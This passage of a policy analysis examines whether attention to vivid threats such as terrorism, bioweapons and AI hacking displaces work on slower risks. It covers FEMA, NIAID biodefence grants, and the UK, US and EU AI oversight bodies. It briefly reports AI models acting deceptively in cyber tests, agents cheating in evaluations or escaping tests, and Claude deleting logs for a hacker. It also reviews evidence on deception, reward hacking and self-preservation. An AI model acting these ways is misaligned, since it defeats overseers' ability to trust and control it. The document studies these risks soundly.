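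The usefulness of shared capacity therefore depends on the rules for using it as well as its design. Under Reagan, FEMA's secret network could have helped in a hurricane if disaster staff had been allowed to use it. When one threat dominates, people working on another may also have to present their work as part of the first to keep it going. Doing so probably did little harm to Alabama's evacuation drills, since the steps are much the same in any emergency, but it did not work for the boats.

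Some preparedness work helps with natural disasters or terrorism, but not both. Moving houses off a flood plain does not protect anyone from a bomb, and detecting a terrorist plot is a job for police and intelligence agencies. Mitigation suffered particularly in these years. According to Birkland, Congress cut its funding, made communities compete for grants and required them to pay more of the cost. After September 11, attention to firefighters and other emergency workers further strengthened FEMA's emphasis on response. Mitigation is the closest equivalent in disaster policy to work on a slow risk, because its benefits come years later, if at all. Similarly, an AI oversight office might use the same computers and lawyers for work on hacking and on gradual loss of control, but need different tests of AI models for each.

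### Reforms after Katrina

Katrina was a focusing event for natural disasters, and it reversed some of the changes that followed September 11. Within days, FEMA lifted a hiring freeze on disaster reservists, and it soon added more than 4,000 to the roughly 4,000 it already had. It had also hired more people for the 2004 Florida hurricanes, but let them go at the end of the season.

The Senate committee wanted to dissolve FEMA and replace it with a new agency inside the Department of Homeland Security, as American City & County's *Senate Homeland Security Committee* reports. Congress instead kept FEMA within the department, and the Post-Katrina Reform Act of 2006 gave it back the preparedness work it had lost. Derthick judges that by 2008 the administration's attempt to centralise emergency management had weakened and in some respects failed.

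Terrorism still shaped the department's grant guidance for 2006, which allowed states to prepare for natural catastrophes only through activities that also built capabilities related to terrorism. The administration then replaced the national response plan, and Birkland writes that it tried to draft the new version with almost no input from state and local emergency managers.

Skilled staff were harder to restore than legal powers. When Katrina struck, FEMA's procurement office had 36 staff, although a department study had found that it needed at least 95 in a normal year. After the storm, the office began looking for more staff but had trouble finding qualified people. FEMA also planned to fully train every member of its national response teams by June 2006, a goal its chief of response operations called "wishful thinking".

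## Research on ordinary infections after the anthrax letters

FEMA lost money after September 11, but the main American funder of research on infectious diseases got its largest budget increase ever. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others were infected. Congress and the White House responded with a large programme of biodefence research, which looks for vaccines, drugs and tests against microbes that an attacker might release.

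Much of this money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. The institute's director, Fauci (2002), reported in *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* that the president's 2003 budget would give NIAID $4 billion. That was $1.5 billion more than the year before, and the largest single increase for any institute in NIH's history. NIH budgets normally change slowly, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) identifies NIAID as the one major exception, first during the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s and again after 2001.

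Tuberculosis and hospital infections kill people every year, but no single event draws attention to them. In basic research on bacteria, a discovery about how cells work may take decades to lead to a drug. By 2005 many microbiologists believed that the new biodefence programme was damaging both basic research and research on these common infections.

### The open letter

In March 2005 the journal *Science* published *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, addressed to NIH's director by Altman, Bassler and colleagues. Its 758 signatories had all received NIH grants or helped to award them in bacteriology or mycology, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. They described "a massive efflux of funding, institutions, and investigators" from work unrelated to biodefence, and said NIH was diverting money from projects that mattered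 greatly for public health to projects that mattered little. UCSF (2005) reported that their examples of neglected problems included tuberculosis and antibiotic-resistant pneumonia.

They supported this with counts of grants before and after 2001. The last column of the table adjusts for the second period being eight months shorter than the first.

| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
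|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible bioweapon agents, such as anthrax and plague | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
| Standard laboratory microbes | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

Biologists study standard laboratory microbes because they are easy to grow and reveal how cells work in general. If the counts are right, work on ordinary microbes fell in absolute terms as biodefence grew, which would suggest that biodefence displaced it. According to Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency*, a group of 77 scientists who worked inside NIH soon joined the criticism, and Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers.

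### NIAID's reply

NIAID answered within two weeks in its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). The institute first argued that the money was new and that the administration had already decided to spend it on biodefence. If NIH had not received it, the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security would have, and those departments might not have funded university microbiologists at all.

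NIAID also denied that it had cut anything else and published its budgets and grant numbers. The grant numbers for 2005 are estimates, and the biodefence budget for 2003 leaves out $371 million for buildings.

| NIAID | 2000 | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefence budget | $33 million | $1,162 million | $1,658 million |
| Budget for everything else | $1,744 million | $2,445 million | $2,646 million |
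| Biodefence research grants | 82 | 491 | 887 |
| Other research grants | 3,168 | 3,478 | 3,280 |

The institute conceded that the number of other grants had dropped slightly since 2003. It blamed the rising cost of each grant at a time when its budget had almost stopped growing. Success rates were similar in 2004, at 25.9 per cent for biodefence applications and 23.5 per cent for the rest.

Its third argument was that biodefence research would help against natural infections. The programme covered more than 50 organisms, including influenza, salmonella, drug-resistant tuberculosis and the virus behind the international SARS outbreak of 2003. Many bacteria share the same basic machinery, so a drug developed against one might work against others. Existing anthrax and plague projects had also moved from the general microbiology budget to biodefence funding, which left more of the general budget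 for other microbes. Between 2000 and 2004, NIAID's spending on tuberculosis research rose by 105 per cent and on salmonella by 270 per cent.

Finally, NIAID criticized the signatories' method. The signatories had relied on four of NIH's panels of scientists who assess applications, although 30 panels were reviewing NIAID's bacterial physiology grants by 2004. They had also searched a public database for words in project summaries, and "plague" appears in the summaries of many projects that do not study plague bacteria. NIAID also objected to the unequal periods, but the adjusted figures show that this explains only part of the decline.

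### Displacement, dilution or spillover

NIAID's spending on everything except biodefence grew by 52 per cent between 2000 and 2005, although the share of the institute's budget going to this work fell from 98 to 61 per cent. Across the whole of NIH, spending outside biodefence grew by 50 per cent in the same years. Funding for NIAID's ordinary research therefore grew about as fast as funding at institutes with no large biodefence programme, which is good evidence that biodefence did not take money from it.

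NIAID spent 40 per cent more on grants outside biodefence in 2005 than in 2000, but it funded only 3.5 per cent more of them because the average grant cost about a third more. The number of grants fell by 6 per cent between 2003 and 2005. A microbiologist looking for a grant in 2005 could therefore be right that support was shrinking, even though NIAID was right that its spending had risen.

Biodefence was probably not the main reason for that fall. Congress had doubled NIH's budget over the five years to 2003. NIH (2005), in slides for a meeting on bacteriology that May, blamed the end of the doubling for declines in grant numbers across the agency. The share of NIH applications that succeeded dropped from 34 per cent in 2001 to 24 per cent in 2005, according to California Healthline's *More Federal Research Funding Going Toward Biodefense*. Kei Koizumi, a budget analyst at the American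 Association for the Advancement of Science, told reporters that biodefence dollars were, "I guess, crowding out" other research. The two explanations are compatible, because the biodefence money was an addition in 2003, but once the total stopped growing, reserving money for biodefence left NIAID less to spend on everything else.

The slides also help to explain why the signatories' counts looked so much worse than NIAID's. Grants approved by the four standing panels fell by 46 per cent, from 222 in 2000 to 119 in 2004, but a large part of that drop occurred because NIH had begun sending many of the applications to special panels attached to the four. With the special panels included, approvals fell by 12 per cent, from 276 to 242. Ordinary work could have lost more than that, because the special panels may have approved some biodefence projects.

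The evidence of a real loss is strongest for research on standard laboratory microbes. The two panels for microbial physiology and genetics, with their special panels, approved 119 grants in 2000 and 86 in 2004. However, NIAID had always funded only about a fifth of the grants these panels approved. Most of the money came from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which accounted for 18 of the 33 lost grants, compared with five for NIAID. The total had also reached 131 in 2003, the first year of the large biodefence budget, so the evidence for a decline comes from a single bad year.

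The growth in tuberculosis and salmonella research looks like spillover from biodefence, but NIAID chose which diseases to list and gave percentages without dollar amounts, so a sixfold increase may mean little if the starting figure was tiny. Malaria research grew by 40 per cent, slightly less than the growth in the institute's total spending outside biodefence. A project on drug-resistant tuberculosis could also count as biodefence, so a fall in "non-biodefence" grants might include work on ordinary infections that had only changed category. After comparing the two sides' data, Miller concluded in *Biodefense spending by the numbers* that it was "certainly not a clear picture".

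### Help in later outbreaks

Most of the biodefence money went to programmes that also had other purposes. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) adds up civilian biodefence budgets from 2001 to 2014, using the proposed budget for the final year. Of the $78.8 billion total, $64.9 billion was for programmes with wider goals, such as helping hospitals cope with a sudden rush of patients. This is the research equivalent of all-hazards planning. However, the classification doesn't measure what the programmes achieved, and a programme could qualify with biodefence as one of several aims.

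Biodefence money helped scientists sequence the genomes of representatives of most major human, animal and plant pathogens, according to *The Role of Genomics in the Identification, Prediction, and Prevention*. The government also paid for 13 regional and two national high-security laboratories. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* says planners wanted them to help in natural outbreaks as well as attacks. Another result from the same period, according to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, was the power of American regulators to allow unapproved medical products in an emergency. They used this power for COVID-19 tests and vaccines.

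Support for ordinary public health work did not last as long. Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought equipment and hired staff after 2001, but *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of such laboratories, says the surge in spending was brief. Sell and Watson report that proposed 2014 funding for state and local preparedness was 30 per cent below the 2002 level, and that funding for the hospital programme was due to fall to 46 per cent below its 2006 level. Peters and Hogwood found that new government offices tend to outlast the public interest that created them. After the anthrax letters, genome data and legal powers seem to have lasted better than budgets for local staff.

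None of this shows how much worse later outbreaks would have been without the money. There is therefore strong evidence that the spending produced tools and facilities useful against ordinary infections, but weak evidence that it saved lives. A fair test would also compare these results with what the same billions would have achieved if Congress had spent them directly on natural infections, though it might never have approved so much for that purpose.

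### Whether researchers followed the money

The signatories had complained about losing people as well as money, and NIAID's reply was much weaker about people. Asked whether researchers were leaving other fields for biodefence, the institute neither denied it nor gave numbers. It said that scientists in either field add to knowledge of infectious disease, and that biodefence gave experienced researchers new questions to work on. Influenza specialists had similarly turned to SARS in 2003, and NIAID believed this had not harmed influenza research.

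Its own grant numbers suggest that many people did move. Biodefence grants rose from 82 to 887 in five years, about as long as a doctorate takes, so most of the people leading these projects must already have been working on something else. Some had always studied anthrax or plague and were now funded from a different budget, and others may have added a biodefence grant without giving up their earlier work. Checking what each new grant holder had studied before 2001 would settle the question.

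*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how scientists respond when NIH offers grants for particular topics. It found that persuading a scientist to move even to a slightly different topic takes a substantial amount of money. This should protect research on slower threats, because most scientists stay where they are. But Myers also found signs that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. The subject they leave could therefore lose a larger share of its ability than of its scientists.

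Scientists can change topics faster when they have stronger reasons. About 5 per cent of academic papers published after May 2020 concerned COVID-19, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. The threat of losing funding may also prompt scientists to switch. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) examined American scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China and then found it harder to win grants as relations between the two countries worsened. They tended to change topics, and those who did lost less federal funding. This does not prove that switching protected their funding, because more adaptable scientists might have done better anyway.

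Spending more on a subject also buys less when few people and laboratories can do the work. *Pathogen Security* summarises a study by Dias and colleagues of papers published per million dollars of research funding:

| Microbe | Before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the security rules | 26 | 17 |

Papers on anthrax and Ebola became more numerous, but each cost far more. A shortage of specialists may be one reason, but new security rules also slowed the work, and some of the money went to developing drugs and vaccines, which produces fewer papers than basic research. The comparison with *Klebsiella* suggests that costs were rising in other research too, though by much less.

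### New money and scarce specialists

Suppose 100 trained microbiologists work on ordinary infections, and Congress funds 50 new biodefence posts without cutting any existing budget. If 30 of those posts go to people from the original 100, only 70 remain on ordinary infections until universities train replacements. That is displacement, but accounts of the kind NIAID mainly relied on in its defence would show only dilution, because the old budget is intact.

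How long the shortage lasts depends on training. In its slides, NIH credits the biodefence money with increasing the number of scientists as well as the number of projects, so the field may have recovered some of what it lost. But people who leave research altogether are hard to replace. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) points out that research staff have scarce skills, acquired at high cost to themselves and the public. NIH's most common grant lasts four or five years before it comes up for renewal, and a successful new application typically takes 8 to 20 months. A laboratory that loses a grant in a bad year may lose its staff before it wins another.

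Funding work on a new threat with new money therefore protects a slower problem's budget immediately, but it protects the workforce only if the funder can find people elsewhere or pays to train them. Similarly, if a government created a well-funded team to study AI-run hacking and recruited the few specialists already studying gradual loss of control, research on loss of control could shrink even if its budget stayed the same.

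## Which risks government AI institutes test

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that examines the most capable AI models. These bodies have few specialists and a long list of possible tests, so they face the same choice the infectious disease institute did after 2001. In 2025 the British and American governments renamed their institutes and directed both towards security threats such as hacking and biological weapons. The EU instead put loss of control on a short list of risks that AI companies must assess.

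### Britain's new name and new team

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee on science and technology. He wrote that the institute would focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He had also launched a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

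Kyle removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work. He said his department was dealing with them in other ways, but the two programmes he named concern discrimination and the safe adoption of AI by businesses, and neither is obviously about freedom of speech. The institute may have lost little work, since none of the 25 posts on AISI's blog from before the renaming mentions either subject in its title or summary. Some unpublished work may have ended, but the letter is better evidence that the institute's mandate narrowed than that its staff changed jobs.

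Kyle's letter mentions loss of control only in the last paragraph before the closing courtesies. Citing the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. He announced no new team to work on it, but in March 2025 AISI was hiring for two teams that work against loss of control and one that works against misuse. One of the loss-of-control teams studies alignment, which means making AI systems reliably act as people intend, and the other studies control, which means limiting the damage from a system that does not.

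Kyle gave two reasons for the new name, public expectations and a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in AI abilities that matter for national security. No major AI hacking incident had prompted the change. The second reason is the right kind because it concerns the size of the threat. But the government had other motives too. A ministerial statement of the same day, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), opens with the government's plan to make Britain a centre of the AI industry and presents security as a condition for that. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, interpreted the change as a turn towards defence. A government that wanted AI investment and closer ties with its military researchers would have liked the word "security" even if the threat had not grown.

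### What the British institute works on

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, divides the risks into six areas. Three are mainly about people using AI to do harm: cyberattacks, crime, and dangerous science. A fourth, human influence, covers manipulation and persuasion by AI. The fifth, autonomous systems, covers active loss of control, including whether models could get around their restrictions and whether they are inclined to try. The sixth, societal resilience, is defined as the risks that emerge as advanced AI spreads through the economy and society. It comes closest to gradual loss of control, though the definition is broad enough to cover many other risks.

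By then the institute had more than 80 automated cyber tests and a set of 50 tasks on whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The autonomy team also worked with the cyber team to plan mock attacks on an AI company's computers, which would test whether a model could steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A later survey of the institute's results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, shows that AISI was still measuring self-replication alongside chemistry and biology. The House of Lords Library quotes the report's conclusion that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control "are improving", and adds that nobody knows whether models would use them.

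The institute also funds outside research through the Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025 that awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, contributed £5.6 million to the fund, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. When the project began, the UK government quoted the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, calling alignment urgent and "under-resourced". Irving was speaking for a fund that needed donors, but £27 million is a modest sum for a problem he thinks could have global consequences.

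The October 2026 budget added more money, at a time when AI hacking was constantly in the news. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports a package of around £600 million. The largest part is for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026) reports another £130 million for cyber defence. AISI itself gets an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. American comparisons of the two countries' institutes imply that AISI's yearly budget is between $80 million and $90 million, or roughly £60 million to £67 million. The increase therefore equals nearly two years of spending, though its yearly effect depends on how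 long the money has to last.

Protecting a country's computers costs far more than paying researchers to think about a problem, and would even if the two risks were equal. The gap between £130 million for cyber defence and £27 million for alignment is therefore not enough to show neglect. It is more useful to compare the institute's own work before and after the vivid threat arrived.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability alarmed governments. The table uses AISI's blog to roughly compare the institute's work before and after it published its own evaluation of Mythos. It sorts posts by title and summary, covering the half-year before the evaluation and the half-year or so that began with it.

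| Subject of the post | October 2025 until the Mythos evaluation | Mythos evaluation to 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and cybercrime | 4 | 6 |
| Active loss of control | 6 | 8 |
| Everything else | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 25 | 29 |

Posts about cyber risks became more common, and so did posts about models that deceive, cheat or evade oversight, so the counts don't suggest that cyber work displaced the other work. However, the numbers are small, a post may represent two weeks' work or a year's, and several posts could fit either category. AISI also says that it cannot publish everything it does.

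The overlap between the rows is more informative than the totals. Four of the eight later posts on loss of control concern models that misbehaved in cyber tests or simulated attacks. One of them reports an incident in August 2026 involving models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) quotes a description of the models' behaviour as "novel and potentially deceptive". The institute was testing for hacking ability and found a control problem, a very direct form of spillover. Without those four posts, the count for loss of control would have fallen from six to four. The cyber work may therefore have added to research on control while also shifting it towards the kinds of failure that cyber tests reveal.

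The prime minister's attention to hacking has also spilled over to loss of control. In November 2026, Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), at the same appearance he read out a warning from AISI that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He also called the speed at which AI had grown in salience "unbelievable".

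For active loss of control, the British case looks like spillover, with some dilution possible because cyber and biological work also grew. Hacking does not explain all of the increase. Models became more capable in 2026 and behaved worse in tests, and that evidence would have justified more work on loss of control anyway. Before the autumn's attacks, a minister had also said that the government was supporting the institute's alignment work "in particular", in a Lords debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. In the same answer, the minister turned to a £1.1 billion plan for British AI hardware, many times the institute's yearly budget. If anything is competing with AI oversight for government money, it is more likely to be industrial policy than cyber defence.

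### "Demonstrable risks" in the United States

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* says it is to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" when it evaluates models. The centre's name has since changed to include "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, has replaced "AI" with "SI" on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* and left the sentence about demonstrable risks unchanged.

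The word "demonstrable" matters more than the three examples because it sets a standard of evidence. An evaluator can demonstrate that a model finds flaws in software by giving it software to examine, but nobody can demonstrate in the same way that next year's model would resist correction, or that a country could not take back decisions it had handed to machines. Read strictly, the instruction excludes gradual loss of control and makes active loss of control a borderline case.

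In practice the centre has read it less strictly. NIST's page has a research post about AI agents that cheat in evaluations, which is closely related to whether people can trust what a model does unsupervised. The centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. In his list, Lutnick also tells the centre to look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems. Methods for finding behaviour that an adversary planted might well help to find deception that a model learned by itself.

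Lutnick justified the change by saying that officials had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and that innovators would no longer be bound by them. He did not cite an attack or new test results. The centre is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and to secure American dominance of international standards. The change came about ten months before Mythos, so the later hacking scare cannot have caused the new mandate. The stated reasons are political and industrial. The FBI's move to immigration in the same year was similar in this way.

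### A centre with $15 million

CAISI has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Congress appropriated up to $10 million, and a government technology fund lent another $10 million over two years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) leaves out the loan, gives the budget as $10 million and puts it at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes the loan and says that the British institute, AISI, has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of all government spending.

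IFP also estimated that doing everything the administration has asked of the centre would cost up to $84 million a year. A limited version, at $26 million, would test new models for the dangers that officials worry about most, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and look for backdoors and propaganda in Chinese models, but much of the other work would have to wait. IFP expects that a limited centre could not join DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack, whereas a fully funded one could spare a small team. These are an advocate's estimates, but they suggest that a director with too little money would keep the tests with an obvious use this year and cut the research on control first.

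So far the hacking scare has not brought the centre much money. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, but it drew up the request before Mythos appeared. In late June, over two months after Mythos, a House committee took up a bill to establish the centre in law. According to Transformer, a procedural rule kept the bill's figure at $20 million, though some members wanted to authorise far more.

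The centre has meanwhile lost standing. In April the White House removed its new director after four days, and his successor left within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and the centre played only a minor part in the decisions about Mythos. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had since been asked to report informally to the White House. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while others fear that White House officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

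Losing a director or the right to publish hurts cyber testing, which the mandate favours, as much as any other work, so none of this is a case of one risk displacing another. The mandate makes displacement likely, especially in so small an office, but does not prove it. Comparing the number of people working on loss of control before June 2025 with the number now would settle whether that work has been displaced, but the public budget figures cover only the whole centre. The budget has hardly grown, so there has been little new money to dilute or help the slower work.

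### Europe's list of four

The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, sets out how the makers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the Act. Companies that follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must therefore assess loss of control even when cyberattacks are getting more public attention.

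The code gives work on loss of control the kind of protection that annual aid budgets had in Scott and colleagues' study, but it ensures only that companies assess the risk, not that they do it well. A company could put fifty people on cyberattacks and two on loss of control and still submit a chapter on each of the four risks. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the rules, could divide its staff's time just as unevenly, because the list of risks applies only to companies. The Commission's inquiries into the AI agents that escaped their tests in 2026 suggest that officials are spending some time on active loss of control. Only the Office's staffing and completed reviews for each of the four risks, from before and after the escapes, would show whether those inquiries take people from other work or bring in new ones.

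Politics can also undo this arrangement, because the duty lasts only as long as the law behind it. According to Kayser-Bril, the Commission's president has already tried to weaken that law. Weakening it would reduce work on all four risks together, and an observer who looked only at loss of control might mistake the reduction for displacement.

### Whether every risk should meet the same standard

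An office told to focus on demonstrable risks needs to know how well each risk has been demonstrated. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined the evidence for active loss of control. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that a dangerous system would need or that would make it more dangerous, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They asked whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. Three researchers scored the answers independently and settled differences by majority vote.

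| Property | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception, reward hacking, agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing what the designers wanted, and goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that matches the designers' goal only in training. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested. "Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, so it does not mean "unlikely". No property received a stronger rating, and no study scored well on whether its result would hold in the real world.

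Uuk and colleagues argue that this weakness comes partly from the structure of the risk. A hacking test can come close to the real harm because a simulated company network is much like a real one. Loss of control requires several things to go wrong together, including some that a responsible researcher cannot allow to happen. Proving completely that a model could escape, copy itself and survive on other people's computers would require letting it do so. They conclude that this kind of risk can look less well evidenced than a simpler one even when the danger is comparable, so applying a single threshold to every risk is not neutral.

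Suppose two risks are equally real, but one depends on a single fact and the other on four, and researchers have a 70 per cent chance of proving any one fact that is true. The first risk passes the threshold 70 per cent of the time. If the proofs are independent, the second passes only about 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). An agency that funds whatever has passed will mostly fund risks like the first, and will believe it is following the evidence.

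The example assumes that all four facts are true, which is the main point in dispute. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the second risk would have a 24 per cent chance of being real, and an agency would be right to rank it lower. A long chain of conditions makes a danger less likely as well as harder to prove. Uuk and colleagues don't claim to know how the eight properties combine, and they decline to turn their verdicts into one figure for loss of control. Their argument therefore supports asking what evidence could reasonably exist for each risk, but not assuming that loss of control is as dangerous as the better-proven threats.

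They are just as clear that regulators with limited resources, such as the EU's AI Office and national institutes, should not dismiss loss of control but should also avoid "diverting resources from risks with stronger evidentiary foundations." Societies that tried to guard against every imaginable danger would exhaust themselves. The case for this warning is strong. Hackers are already harming people, and companies often fix the flaws that cyber tests expose. An office that moves its testers from cyber risks to loss of control gives up that known benefit for an uncertain one.

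The evidence may also be weak because there is little to find. The two studies of self-replication reached opposite conclusions, and the most rigorous study of situational awareness found evidence against it. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more notice than null ones, so the full record may be less alarming than their sample. Three of the six researchers hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so their caution is more persuasive. However, they assessed models only up to mid-2025, so their review doesn't cover what AISI found in its 2026 cyber tests.

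With a fixed budget, the two recommendations conflict, because extra work on loss of control leaves less money for other work. Uuk and colleagues offer a partial solution. Tests of persuasion and self-replication help address both loss of control and misuse. AISI's experience supports this idea, since its cyber tests produced half of the findings it later published on loss of control. It also suggests that the word "demonstrable" excludes fewer risks than it did in 2025. If a model attacks real organisations without permission during a test, that risk is demonstrable, and CAISI could now study the behaviour without straining its mandate.

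Uuk and colleagues, like Bengio and colleagues, leave out passive loss of control. Uuk and colleagues also exclude delegated control, in which a system acts on its estimate of what people would approve of without waiting for instructions. Both groups had reasons to limit the scope of their reviews, but a regulator who relied on them would find little assessment of gradual loss of control to weigh against other risks.

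The British institute, AISI, has done some work related to slower risks. In the six months before its Mythos evaluation, it published an analysis of what AI agents do, based on 177,000 of the tools they use, and a pilot study of AI's effect on productivity at work. In the six months after, its only post to touch on the subject announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience. Two studies are too few to show a trend, and others may be under way. But if work on hacking has displaced anything at AISI, it is more likely to have displaced this work than the research on models that deceive their overseers.

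## AI hacking and the American response to Claude Mythos

In June 2025, when Lutnick told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks, nobody had reported a hacking campaign run mostly by AI. Anthropic published the first such report that November. By June 2026, the administration, which had promised to free AI companies from regulation, had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models.

### Two hacking campaigns and one hearing

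In September 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's Claude models to try to break into about 30 organisations, according to a House Homeland Security Committee letter to Anthropic (2025). AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations, according to Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on why some AI incidents alarm officials and others do not.

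Congress reacted quickly but briefly. On November 26, Republican leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic, Google and a quantum security company to testify. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* describes the December 17 hearing, which had four witnesses and also covered quantum computing and cloud services. The committee's announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), mentions two cybersecurity bills that the House passed in November, but both had been before Congress since at least September, so they were not a response to the report. Digital Spirits found no larger reaction in Washington than the hearing, and by the new year news coverage had turned to other subjects.

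The second campaign drew even less attention. From December 2025, an unknown hacker used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies for about a month. Gambit Security, the Israeli company that discovered the breaches, said the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026). The hacker claimed to be looking for flaws to earn a legitimate reward. Claude objected to instructions to delete logs, but complied after the hacker gave it a detailed plan of attack. Anthropic confirmed the misuse and banned the accounts. The scale of the theft is in dispute because Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute found no sign of a breach.

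Digital Spirits calls this attack "wildly under-reported" and suggests that incidents get more attention when someone with authority stresses that they matter. Cybersecurity firms publicised the Mexican breaches, whereas Anthropic publicised the Chinese campaign. But attention to Anthropic's report faded within weeks even though it had reached front pages, so an authoritative source was not enough to sustain attention. American officials also had less reason to act on an attack against another country. Neither campaign is likely to have drawn much oversight away from slower AI risks, because neither led to much new oversight.

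### From a restricted release to export controls

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations. The announcement described only an ability to hack, yet the government responded to it far more strongly than it had to two real hacking campaigns. One reason may be that it worried powerful people. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was concerned about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

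In early May, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The White House then prepared an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, but officials disagreed about how restrictive it should be and how much of it should be compulsory. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the president abruptly postponed the order in late May and signed a nearly identical version on June 2.

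Ten days later the government went much further. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to warn that users could get around the safeguards on Mythos and Claude Fable, its general-use counterpart. The next evening, Lutnick's department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

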